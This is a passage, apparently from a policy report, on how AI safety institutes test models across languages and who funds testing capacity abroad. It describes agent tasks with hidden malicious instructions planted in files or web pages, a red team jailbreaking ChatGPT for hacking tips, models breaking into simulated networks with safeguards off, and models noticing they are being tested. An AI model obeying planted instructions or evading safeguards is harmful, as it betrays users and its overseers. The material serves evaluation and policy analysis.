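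*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Singapore's part of the testing, in which two agents each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or web page used in the task contained a hidden malicious instruction. A third group consisted of harmless tasks that were easy to handle unsafely, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which included a password. The institutes simulated all the tools, so no agent could send real money or messages.

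The larger agent, a closed model, passed between 33% and 57% of tasks depending on the language, with an average of 46%. The smaller, open-weight agent averaged 23%. These rates are much lower than in the multilingual exercise, but they partly reflect failures on harmless tasks, which an agent could refuse or be unable to finish. In English, about 30% of harmless tasks ended this way. With only 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight points either way. Neither agent showed a consistent ranking of languages across kinds of risk.

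Human annotators disagreed with one judge model on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and with the other on 23% to 41%. The highest rates were in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. In one task, the user told the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account, and the judges classified the request as harmless.

Drawing on lessons from the previous round, the institutes added a second judge and kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheets. They also divided some of the work. South Korea varied *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, and found no significant effect on safety. It also found that larger models were generally safer, with one exception. France tried a different prompt for the judge. CSIS had hoped for this sort of specialisation, though the questions were modest.

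### What took a local tester to notice

Testing in different languages exposed faults in both the models and the tests. The Malay translation of a request to forge handwriting used *menyalin* ("copy") for "forge". This made the request sound more innocent than it did in English, so comparing the two answers revealed little about the model. In Swahili, one answer began *Samahani, siwezi* ("Sorry, I can't"), but the judge recorded that the model had not refused. Some Telugu answers were too garbled to do any harm, so they could count as safe. In the agent exercise, the tools were computer code. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool, the tool could break and the agent would seem to perform worse in that language.

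A tester who knew only English would have missed most of this, but the tester did not have to work for a foreign government. Canada's institute handled Farsi, Cantonese and Telugu in the multilingual exercise, although none is an official language there. A rich institute can hire translators and annotators, and for many languages that would be far cheaper than helping to set up a new institute. With such staff, it could also have discovered on its own that Japanese prompts were easier to exploit and that the judge was too lenient.

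Testers who know a place are harder to hire than testers who know its language. Canada's Cantonese prompts used the language and cultural references of Hong Kong, but the institute judged the answers by the laws and norms that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. A tester in Hong Kong would have started from Hong Kong law. One prompt, meant to test whether a model would help infringe copyright, involved T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem's copyright had already expired in Canada, so the prompt could not test this.

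Kenya made this kind of local contribution to the agent exercise. Most of the fraud tasks came from existing public test sets, but Kenya wrote ten new ones, with their own tools, on subjects such as phishing and impersonation. A country's own testers are well placed to know which frauds people there face. Ten tasks are too few to show how useful that knowledge is, but having a partner write local tasks is a better model for assistance than paying it to repeat an American test.

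### The Network's guide for evaluators

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science turned some of these lessons into a guide for new evaluators. It advises them to define what they want to measure, choose a suitable test, and try it on a few questions before paying for a full run. It also advises them to keep complete logs, repeat questions to measure random variation, and record whether the model's safeguards were on. Evaluators who use a judge model are advised to check its verdicts against human ones on a representative sample, which the Japanese results support.

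The guide's most precise advice is about elicitation. Evaluators who tune their prompts on the questions they use for the final score will overstate the model's ability, so the guide recommends splitting the questions into three sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the end. The percentages are only a rule of thumb, since the number of questions in a set usually matters more than its share of the total. A small test can easily leave too few questions in the final set. If a new institute keeps 25 of its 100 Swahili questions for the final score and the model passes about half of them, the standard error is 10 points, so the institute could easily miss a gap as large as most of those between English and other languages.

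Several problems remain open:

- Evaluators can note when a model mentions that it may be in a test, but they have no settled way to measure awareness that it does not express.
- They have no robust method for preventing a model from refusing test questions when they want to measure its ability.
- The members have not decided whether cheaper versions of a test, which use less computing power, count as good practice.
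- Nor have they decided which steps an evaluator with few resources should put first.

The last two matter most for assistance because they determine how little a new institute can spend and still produce results that others trust. France advises starting with light tests, but the Network has not yet adopted that advice. The guide also has no section on translation, even though two of the three joint exercises were largely about it. According to the AI Security Institute, Singapore's institute has written separately about testing whole AI systems as people use them, not just the underlying models. The members plan to work on further guidance, particularly for agents.

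The guide shows one way a leading state can gain from the Network. It builds on an American document, NIST AI 800-2. NIST (2026) reported that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of the American center's efforts, and that the center would keep advocating for US interests in the Network. The United States has thus influenced how its partners test, even though it skipped two of the joint exercises.

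### British tests of American models

The British AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested much newer models for more dangerous abilities. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports how Anthropic's model performed on the institute's hacking tests in April 2026. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises in which it had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025.

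Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%. The network was also an easy target, with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but a later version solved it in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's full attack simulations.

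To get a harder test, the institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which it predicted no model released in 2026 would defeat, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the new network, unlike The Last Ones, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted route in. The models started with a connection to the network but no password, and were told only to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the research division.

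| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | 11 of 11 completed | None |
| Median time | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of a successful run | $168 | $429 | – |

Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the run counts, and Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the times and costs. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, at 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least about 74% under these conditions. At the median price, all 12 of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs would have cost about $2,000, and the main expense of the evaluation was designing a suitable network to attack.

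The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards against hacking. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team watching for intruders, and the testers had disabled one of Windows' main defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of whether they could have got in from outside. However, Help Net Security notes that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved their performance.

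### What developers and governments did with the results

The red team provides the clearest example of a British test leading to a repair. It has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, and in spring 2026 it needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The team's leader said in a New York Times report, carried by The Indian Express, that developers try to fix what the team finds and then report back. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the companies would also have little reason to keep cooperating if the findings were useless to them.

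The effect of the hacking tests on developers is harder to see. Before GPT-6.2 Astra's release, OpenAI had already said that its preliminary evaluations could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability. One way for a model to meet that definition is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. Zero Energy came close to testing that, so the British result supported a warning OpenAI had already given. The result was also published two weeks after the model's public release. According to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, OpenAI responded that the public version has stricter limits and that users need separate vetting for its cybersecurity functions. OpenAI was describing existing safeguards rather than changes made in response to the test.

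The British government used the result more directly. The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix known weaknesses within hours instead of days. It thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided. It also expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. AISI had found that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones on hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. A forecast like this is useful to any government, including those without access to the closed models.

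How much the United States learned from Britain's findings depends on what it already knew. Axios reported that the US government's testing center and the National Security Agency also had Mythos Preview in April. If they ran similar simulations, the British findings did little more than confirm what they knew. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, did not have the model then. But Britain published its findings six days after Anthropic announced Mythos, so CISA and American companies could read them for free.

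The joint exercises had less visible effects. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, cited the multilingual results in a brief on attacks that mix or switch languages. The citation shows that the industry noticed the findings, but not that any developer retrained a model because of them.

### What this evidence says about aid

Britain's results show that a capable partner can be useful to a leading state, but not that aid can create one. Britain funded its institute itself and had a large pool of AI researchers, its own intelligence agencies and good relations with the developers. SpecterOps, an American security company, also helped it with Zero Energy. A country without these advantages might not build an equally capable institute even if a donor gave it the same budget.

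Evidence is missing on *additionality*, the part of a result that would not have happened without the assistance. Kenya is the closest case among the Network's members, and its testers did real work in two exercises. Those exercises compared models and methods of judging, but they did not measure the testers' skill before and after they received help. A better study would give a new institute a model whose flaws an experienced institute had already listed, and count how many it found. The new institute would then receive training and test a different model, alongside a similar institute that had received no training.

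The 2024 pilot includes a very small example of help that worked. Singapore's staff corrected a score that was more than six points too low after going through their code and logs with the American and British teams. This took a few weeks and no large grant, but Singapore already had a funded institute, its own testing software and staff who could act on what they learned.

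## Who pays for evaluation capacity abroad, and the arguments for and against

Few countries have a funded institute like Singapore's, and hardly anyone is paying to set one up in the countries that don't. Governments have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI in poorer countries, but most of that money goes to research, data centres and applications in fields such as health and farming. None of the funders below has announced a grant for another government to hire its own testers.

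### What donors have paid for

The largest of these programmes with a safety component is AI for Development (AI4D). Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO) funds it jointly with the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that supports research in poorer countries. IDRC started AI4D in 2020 with Sweden's development agency. Britain joined in November 2023 for a new phase worth nearly C$70 million, including C$11.2 million from IDRC, according to IDRC's *Combining forces for a new phase of AI for development*. In June 2024 the two governments extended the programme to the Indo-Pacific and added C$41.6 million, most of it British. IDRC's *Combatting inequality with safe, responsible AI in the Indo-Pacific region* puts the new total at C$100 million, although the two sums add up to nearly C$112 million.

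Most of this money builds AI capacity in general. In the Indo-Pacific, it pays for postgraduate training, computing power, open datasets, support for innovators and some work on governance. Computing power alone can cost far more than a policy lab. IDRC is spending C$8.4 million over three years to give African researchers access to computing power, according to its *Africa Compute Initiative*.

The African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which opened at the University of Cape Town in October 2025, is the part of AI4D closest to testing. The university runs it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation that works mainly on Africa. It is the twelfth AI4D lab in sub-Saharan Africa and the first devoted to policy and governance, according to IDRC's *AI4D expands to address safety, peace, security and social impact of AI*. The Hub will develop tools for detecting risks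 in several African languages and train students and policymakers, according to the UK government's *UK announces major AI for development initiatives at G20 in South Africa*. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) adds that it should help test ways of reducing the risks of advanced AI.

Neither funder gave an amount when it announced the Hub. IDRC's *Lab for the Ethics, Policy and Scaling of Responsible AI (LEPSAI)* describes a similar grant of C$2 million over four years. If the Hub receives about as much, it would account for 2% of AI4D's funding, and its yearly income would be less than 0.5% of the British institute's.

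So far the Hub has worked more on oversight than on evaluation. One of its main projects examines the harm that AI does to women and girls, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Researchers meet community organisations in "learning circles" and compile a register of these harms. In 2026 the UCT AI Initiative, the university's AI centre, also advertised a master's fellowship in AI governance and "harm mapping". A register of harms can help a regulator decide what to look for, but compiling one would not train anybody to run the anthrax test.

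Announcements about AI "evaluation" in poorer countries can mislead, because aid officials often use the word for something other than safety testing. Alongside the Hub, the UK government announced a £2.75 million AI Evidence Alliance for Social Impact, to which it contributes £1 million. The alliance will run experiments to find out which AI tools help people in Africa and Asia. Such an experiment might show that a tutoring app does not improve exam results, but it would not show what someone could make the underlying model do.

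The $11 million that the Network announced at its launch in November 2024 was not for testing either. It was for research on synthetic content, meaning text, images, audio and video that AI has generated, and on how to detect it and prevent its harmful uses. According to a fact sheet from the US Department of Commerce, the money came from six funders:

- the US Agency for International Development (USAID), $3.8 million
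- the Knight Foundation, $3 million
- South Korea, $1.8 million a year for four years
- Australia's national science agency, about $1.4 million a year
- the AI Safety Fund, which AI developers and charities support, $1 million
- the Omidyar Network, $250,000

The total counts only one of South Korea's four years of funding, and would be about $16.7 million with all four. Only USAID's share was expressly for partner countries, and synthetic content was one of several purposes for that share.

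The US government has since shut down USAID, which left many, if not all, of the agency's digital programmes without funding, as Chinasa Okolo reports in *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (2026). The $3.8 million therefore probably did little for partner countries. The United States had also announced $15 million for AI capacity-building and then $33 million through the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, which it launched with large technology companies in 2024. Okolo describes the partnership as no longer operating. The US now offers something closer to export promotion. In July 2026 it launched AI SPARK, which gives Southeast Asian governments financial and technical support to use American AI in public services, according to CNA's *US-China AI race*.

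Some funding flows between rich partners. In 2025 Canada's AI safety institute pledged C$1 million to Britain's Alignment Project, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. In 2026 the Astralis Foundation, a private funder, offered about $10 million for work on how "middle powers" can make AI safer, for example as independent evaluators. The countries it has in mind are mostly rich, such as France, Japan and Singapore. Its *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* invited proposals from researchers, writers, builders and conveners, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million. Applications closed on 23 October, and Astralis expected to decide within eight weeks, so some grants may still be undecided.

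### China's offer and the UN's proposals

China is offering training on a larger scale. It has an action plan for AI capacity-building, and its workshops in Shanghai and Beijing have drawn participants from more than 40 countries, according to Okolo. In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars over five years, according to Xinhua's *China to provide 5,000 AI training opportunities for developing countries* (2026). If 100 countries shared the places equally, each would get ten a year. Xi also promised to work with regional bodies such as the African Union to develop centres for applying AI, and to help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system.

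In the same speech, Xi announced the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), according to People's Daily's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026). Twenty-nine countries had signed its founding agreement the day before. Its mandate includes capacity-building, but China emphasizes using AI rather than testing it. *The Global South deserves a say in AI governance* (2026), an opinion article from the Chinese state outlet ECNS, argues that AI is mainly an opportunity for developing countries, which need cheap computing power, open models and trained people.

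China proposed a UN resolution on cooperation in AI capacity-building, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in July 2024 with 143 co-sponsors. The need is large. ECNS reports that the UN often cites an assessment that 118 of its 193 members took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Two years after the resolution, the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva and produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues". Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes this as a way to link existing initiatives, develop shared safety baselines and build capacity, but mentions no budget for it.

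| Programme | Amount | Recipients | Main purpose | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Development (UK and Canada) | C$100m | Universities, labs and innovators in Africa and the Indo-Pacific | AI in general, with some governance | Running |
| African Hub (part of AI4D) | Not announced | University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance | Oversight: research on harms, training | Running |
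| Synthetic-content research | Over $11m | Mostly researchers; $3.8m for partner countries | Detecting AI-generated content and limiting its harms | USAID, one of the six funders, has closed |
| US capacity-building pledges | $15m and $33m | Partner countries | AI in general | Partnership behind the $33m not operating |
| Canadian grant to the Alignment Project | C$1m | Research fund run by Britain's institute | Making AI behave as intended | Pledged in 2025 |
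| Chinese training pledge | 5,000 places | Developing countries | AI in general | Announced July 2026, for five years |
| Astralis call | About $10m | Researchers and others working on middle powers | AI strategy, including independent evaluation | Closed to applications |

### How many states fund training abroad

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) includes an index from November 2026 that gives a rough idea of how common such funding is. Researchers at Renmin University of China and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance wrote the paper, with a co-lead from the University of Cambridge. Contributors came from many Chinese companies and some foreign bodies, including the British Standards Institution. The researchers checked public documents from 24 countries, up to 31 August 2026, against 130 yes-or-no indicators in 22 groups. In each group,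 they gave every country a tier: S (highest), A, B, C or D.

One indicator in the index is whether a government hosts, carries out or funds AI capacity-building for other countries that covers governance, safety or ethics. A country must meet it to reach either of the top two tiers for capacity-building, and the published totals imply that nine of the 24 countries reached one of those tiers. The index has four groups on international cooperation, which gives 96 results for the 24 countries. Of these, 41%, or 39, were in the top two tiers. The other three groups account for 14, seven and nine of the 39, which leaves nine for capacity-building.

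At least nine governments therefore support such training. Britain and Canada clearly meet the condition through AI4D. Others may also meet it, because the researchers publish only the tiers, and a country that trains foreign officials but offers no public safety tools falls into a lower one. Sweden, AI4D's first partner, is not in the sample. The index also does not measure spending, so a government that funds a short ethics course meets this indicator as well as one that funds a testing laboratory.

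The index offers little detail about the countries most likely to receive aid. Only three of its 24 countries are lower-middle-income or low-income: Egypt, Ethiopia and India. As a group, these three are especially weak in technical safety and evaluation. But testing is weak in many richer countries too, since fewer than 40% of the 24 have arrangements for red-teaming and safety audits that the index rates as relatively stable.

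### Why partners may spend too little

The economic argument for paying is that partners underinvest in testing because other countries share the benefit. Suppose an institute would cost Kenya $10 million a year, save Kenyans $7 million and save people elsewhere $9 million. The total savings of $16 million would exceed the cost, but Kenya would lose $3 million a year by paying for the institute alone, so it declines. If other countries contributed $4 million, Kenya would come out $1 million ahead and they would come out $5 million ahead.

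This argument works only if much of the benefit goes abroad. Testing closed models does benefit other countries, but a new institute is unlikely to find much that others missed. Testing local deployments, such as a bank's Swahili-speaking agent, mostly benefits the home country, whose own government has good reason to pay for it. The argument is probably strongest for work between these extremes, such as testing modified open-weight models, or systems in banks and suppliers whose networks connect to those of other countries.

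Even when the benefit goes abroad, a grant may have no additionality, meaning that it changes nothing. If the institute saved Kenyans $11 million instead of $7 million, Kenya would build it without the grant, and the $4 million would pay for no extra testing.

Aid can also replace only part of a partner's spending. Suppose a government plans to spend $3 million on testers, and a donor then gives it $5 million for the same purpose. The finance ministry responds by cutting its own contribution to $1 million. The testers now have $6 million, $3 million more than they would have had without the grant, so 60% of the grant is additional. The other $2 million has in effect paid for whatever the ministry bought with its savings.

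A donor cannot observe what a partner would have done without the grant, and a partner that expects a grant has a reason to wait for it before spending its own money. A grant probably adds little testing in a country like Britain, which already pays for its own testers. It should add more in a country with no testers and no plans to hire any, but an institute there is also most likely to close when the grant ends. Donors have funded so little testing abroad that there is hardly any evidence of the size of these effects.

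A donor could reduce the problem by paying for things a government would be unlikely to buy for itself, such as a test set that several countries can use. It could also require the government to contribute, although that would exclude some of the governments with the greatest need.

### Whether money is what partners lack

Some partners do not lack money. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia's state-backed company HUMAIN has more than $100 billion in planned investment behind it, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). An institute with the same budget as Britain's would cost about 0.05% of the Emirati sum each year, so if a Gulf state has no such institute, the reason is its priorities.

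The Gulf states are unusual, though. *Sovereign by necessity?* notes, citing an index from the Center for a New American Security, that most of the G20 now budget for "sovereign AI" (AI that a country controls itself), but that a few large national projects dominate disclosed government spending. A low-income country might well want testers but be unable to afford them.

Skilled people are also in short supply. The World Internet Conference researchers say progress in safety research and red-teaming is uneven because both depend on specialist teams, accumulated tools and sustained investment. A grant can buy software quickly, but an experienced team takes more than a year to build. A country that offers high salaries before it has trained anyone may just hire testers away from its neighbours.

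However, a lack of money can contribute to a shortage of talent. A research fellowship in Cape Town costs about $20,500 per fellow, according to Manifund's fundraising page *Fund a fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*. The programme had money for six fellows and room for up to nine more, who would have cost about $185,000 in total, so money seems to have limited its size. But the fellowship trains researchers rather than government testers, and an organisation asking for donations has an incentive to stress how much more it could do.

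Training does not guarantee that people stay. If a newly trained Kenyan tester moves to a better-paid job in London, the donor has still added to the world's supply of testers, and a leading state may gain as much as before, but Kenya gains less. An assistance programme meant to build a partner's institute therefore has to pay competitive salaries for some years after the training ends.

A new institute cannot buy access to unreleased models, but it can learn a lot from open-weight models and from systems already in use in its own country.

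### Okolo's argument and competition with China

Okolo, who advises the UN on AI policy and studies AI governance in Africa, makes an unusually full case for American funding of AI capacity-building abroad. The funding would cover capacity-building of every kind, from data centres to university courses, including money for auditors and regulators.

Okolo is mainly concerned with who influences AI standards in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Most future users and developers of AI will live in these regions, and the standards that take shape there could affect AI for decades. If the United States stays away, China and, more covertly, Russia may shape those standards and spread authoritarian ways of governing AI. A country might, for example, buy Chinese infrastructure along with rules that give ministries control of the data and leave little room for independent audits.

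Okolo adds that capable partners are growing markets for American companies and more reliable allies than countries that depend on an adversary for critical technology. Another argument concerns legitimacy. If rich countries write the rules for AI and impose them on everyone else, other governments will have little reason to accept them, and the rules will often fit badly with local law and institutions.

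According to Okolo, China is far ahead in building these relationships. It has announced AI farming projects in Kenya and Nigeria, and many governments like its predictable funding and respect for their sovereignty. The United States has dismantled much of what it had built and concentrates on exports. It wants other countries to adopt American models of AI governance but has no comprehensive federal AI law they could follow.

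Okolo wants the United States to train local auditors, regulators and other oversight staff who understand the technology and the local legal and cultural context. NIST would exchange knowledge with foreign regulators, and partners would define their own frameworks. The commitments would last for decades, regardless of who wins elections. On infrastructure, Okolo prefers deals like the US government's $90 million investment in Cassava Technologies, an African company that builds local capacity with American technology, to deals like the one with the delivery company Zipline. In the Zipline deal, up to $150 million of American money depends on African governments signing contracts worth $400 million.

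China is competing for influence. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that at a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, Chinese officials and executives promoted open models to ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia, while Trump administration officials and the heads of the leading American AI companies stayed away. It is less clear that training and free models change how countries govern AI. Okolo notes that Nigeria's government has expressed support for Chinese governance initiatives, but Nigeria may have had its own reasons for supporting them.

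Recipients can also accept help from both sides. Malaysia has said that it wants to work with both powers on AI, and Okolo expects other countries to do the same. Governments also have more than two potential donors. Dhanani (2026) points out in *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* that China, India and the Gulf states are all expanding what they offer. The more donors a government can choose from, the less influence each is likely to get for its money.

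Aid for testing has an advantage in this competition because it does not have to match China's offer. Chatham House observes that many countries face a difficult choice between closed American systems and open Chinese ones. Testers would help a government make that choice on evidence and check the systems it had already adopted. They might also find serious faults in American products, and a donor mainly interested in influence may not want to pay for that. Such a donor would probably prefer something like AI SPARK, which ties support to the donor country's technology. This is a practical reason to take seriously Okolo's closing advice that the United States stop treating AI engagement mainly as a contest between great powers, although much of Okolo's case is about losing ground to China.

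### Needs at home and changes of government

Funding testers abroad may leave less money for testers at home. The American pledge of $33 million was more than three times the yearly budget of the country's own testing center. A member of Congress could reasonably ask why the center should not get that money instead, particularly since, for closed models, a better tester at home can give the same protection as a second one abroad.

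The objection is weaker for small grants that fund work the home institute cannot easily do. A lab the size of LEPSAI costs about C$500,000 a year, less than a twentieth of the American center's budget. That sum would add little to the center's work on hacking or biology, but in Nairobi it might pay for a small team that knows which frauds Kenyans face and how people describe them in Swahili. The comparison only makes sense if the team tests systems, which IDRC's labs mostly do not.

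Changes of government are a more serious problem. USAID was named in the Network's November 2024 announcement and belonged to a wider group of funders that had promised C$130 million for AI in developing countries a year earlier. Its closure affected both. A young testing institute would be especially vulnerable, because if its grant ends after two years, the staff leave just as they are becoming useful and take their tacit knowledge with them, and a later grant has to start almost from the beginning.

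AI4D has lasted better. A Conservative government in Britain joined it in 2023, and a Labour government backed the Hub in 2025. This may be because the money goes through IDRC, which is a step removed from ministers, and on to universities with other sources of income. Two programmes are too few to show that this made the difference.

### Model risks and deployment risks

Some African researchers think the existing safety agenda would be the wrong thing to fund. Liz Orembo of Research ICT Africa sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. Her paper *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) distinguishes *model risks* from *deployment risks*. Model risks come from what a system is capable of, such as deceiving people or helping someone make a biological weapon. Deployment risks arise when a particular institution uses a system on particular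 people. For example, a credit-scoring system may prevent informal workers from borrowing, or a welfare system may reject applicants and give them no way to appeal.

A model can pass every frontier safety test and still do this kind of harm, because the tests examine only the model, not the institutions around it. Orembo adds that many safety measures assume working courts, strong data protection authorities and an active press. A transparency report is much less useful where no journalist or regulator can act on it.

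Concentrating testing in a few rich countries also leaves gaps in the evidence. Orembo reports that the UN's scientific panel on AI has described machine translations that turned antibiotics into insecticides. Safety tests rarely catch such errors because they seldom include the languages concerned. A donor that funded a copy of the British institute in Nairobi would be paying to repeat its tests on hacking and anthrax, which would not detect a mistranslated prescription.

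This is partly a warning about who sets the agenda. AI4D seems to give its researchers a good deal of freedom. A British security official, for example, would probably not have chosen the Hub's work on gendered harms. Company money is a greater concern. The Global Center on AI Governance lists Google as its partner in a project to build the capacity of African data protection authorities, which may one day have to investigate Google. This doesn't show that Google influenced the training, but a regulator would be in a stronger position if the money came from elsewhere.

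Aid for oversight could serve both sets of concerns, because much of the work is the same. Writing Swahili medical questions for a chatbot, running them, keeping the logs and checking the answers takes most of the skills needed to test whether the chatbot helps with fraud in Swahili. A single office could take reports of a dangerous translation from a hospital and of a hijacked AI agent from a bank, and the regulator following up would need similar powers in both cases. Only about a quarter of the countries in the World Internet Conference index have relatively stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents, so many of the others could benefit from such an office.

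Some spending helps either with security threats such as cyberattacks or with individual grievances such as a rejected welfare application, but not with both. Under a fixed budget, a secure biology laboratory therefore competes with an appeals tribunal for money, and a leading state paying for its own protection will tend to choose the laboratory.

Orembo proposes a regional safety institute under the African Union, because few of Africa's 54 countries could support a sophisticated institute alone. It would pool scarce experts and build on the Union's existing data and AI policies, and civil society groups would report harms that official systems miss. Kenya has joined the Network and set up a regulatory sandbox, a scheme for supervising new AI applications, but it still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported systems. A regional institute would spread the cost and depend less on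 any one national budget, although its members would have to agree on what to test first.

Donors could split the costs in a similar way. A development agency exists to help people in other countries, so it can justify paying for work on welfare appeals and medical translation even if people at home gain nothing. A security ministry can pay for the tests of fraud and hacking, and the two donors can share the cost of staff who do both kinds of work.

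## How the means of testing AI can also be used to cause harm

A donor that pays for tests of fraud and hacking also pays for skills and tools that fraudsters and hackers could use. Nearly everything a tester owns is dual-use in this sense, even a laptop, so the donor needs to know the *marginal harm*, which is how much more damage someone could do with a given skill or tool than with what they could get elsewhere.

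The label covers models, methods and institutions:

- A *dual-use model* is an AI system whose abilities serve both purposes. If it can find the holes in a bank's network, it can help the bank close them or help a thief get in.
- A *dual-use testing method* is a tool or technique that works equally well for testers and attackers, like the algorithm that got an anthrax recipe out of a chatbot.
- A *dual-use institution* works on both AI safety and national security, so its staff, findings and access to models could serve either.

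A testing method can be dangerous even if the model being tested is not, and vice versa. School maths problems are harmless even if the model answering them is dangerous. An algorithm for defeating safeguards is dangerous even if its owner has only tried it on a tutoring app, because it may well work on other models. A donor that keeps its best models to itself but teaches people how to defeat safeguards has therefore dealt with only part of the risk.

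### The parts of evaluation capacity, one by one

General test software such as Inspect is about the safest thing to give away. It sends questions to a model, records the answers and computes a score, none of which helps an attacker much. Artex, by contrast, was also free but breaks into networks. General research software could also speed up work on more powerful AI. But so much of it already exists that one more package probably adds very little, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

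A question set on a dangerous subject is more hazardous. If it includes the answers, it is a source of expert-checked information on that subject. Even without the answers, someone trying to build a model with a dangerous ability could use the score to track their progress. A recent example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the US testing center. The questions are realistic and involve processes that could make either a beneficial or a harmful material. Scale keeps them secret so that no model can have seen them in advance, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. A leak could therefore help someone make a poison and also invalidate the test.

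Elicitation methods improve a model's performance for whoever uses them. The careful prompting that raised a model's reading score in the 2024 pilot would presumably help a criminal just as much. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to think step by step. Testers use this instruction to find out how well a model can perform, and some developers now build it into their products because it produces better answers. Methods for defeating safeguards are more directly harmful, but they can stop working quickly because the developer of a closed model can block them.

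Human hackers can rehearse attacks on a simulated network. A developer can also use one to train an AI agent to carry out attacks, because the network automatically shows whether each attempt succeeded. Simulating an invented company, as in Britain's Zero Energy test, reveals no real organization's secrets, but a faithful copy of a real ministry's network would reveal that ministry's weak points.

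Of the tools used to test AI, models with their safeguards turned off take the least skill to misuse. A stolen set of test questions is most useful to a chemist, and a practice network is most useful to a hacker. But with its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed only a short instruction and $168 to break into Zero Energy.

Trained staff can rebuild many other parts of a testing program from memory. They know which prompts work, roughly what the secret test questions cover, and where safeguards tend to fail. Most will never misuse this knowledge, but a tester whose institute loses its funding may take a job with a spyware company. A new government may also move the whole team to a ministry that wants to read its opponents' messages. Donors who trained nuclear scientists and biologists abroad took similar risks.

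Computing power helps with anything AI can do, including developing deliberately harmful systems. Someone who already had the model could buy almost 6,000 runs like those on Zero Energy for $1 million, so a modest grant could support a great deal of hacking. But training a leading model costs so much more that funding such as IDRC's C$8.4 million for African researchers hardly affects who can do it.

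| Part | Who could misuse it | Can the donor take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| General test software | Anyone, since it is free already | No, but little depends on it |
| Question sets on dangerous subjects | People with some scientific training; developers of harmful models | Not once someone has copied them, though the donor can write new ones |
| Elicitation methods | Anyone with access to a model | No, though developers can block particular attacks on closed models |
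| Simulated networks | Hackers; developers of attacking agents | Yes if the donor hosts the network, no if it has handed over a copy |
| Safeguards-off models | Anyone with a login, including novices | Yes if the model stays on the developer's servers, no if someone copies the parameters |
| Trained staff | The staff themselves and their later employers | No |
| Computing power | Whoever controls the machines | Yes for remote access, hardly ever for machines already delivered |

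The table suggests that the donor should worry less about how powerful a form of support is than about whether it can be withdrawn. A model with its safeguards off is extremely powerful, but if it runs on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off access within minutes. A training course in defeating safeguards seems modest by comparison, but nobody can take back the skills it teaches.

### Four risks of cooperating with rivals

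Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of AI safety research rivals such as the United States and China could do together. They set out four risks:

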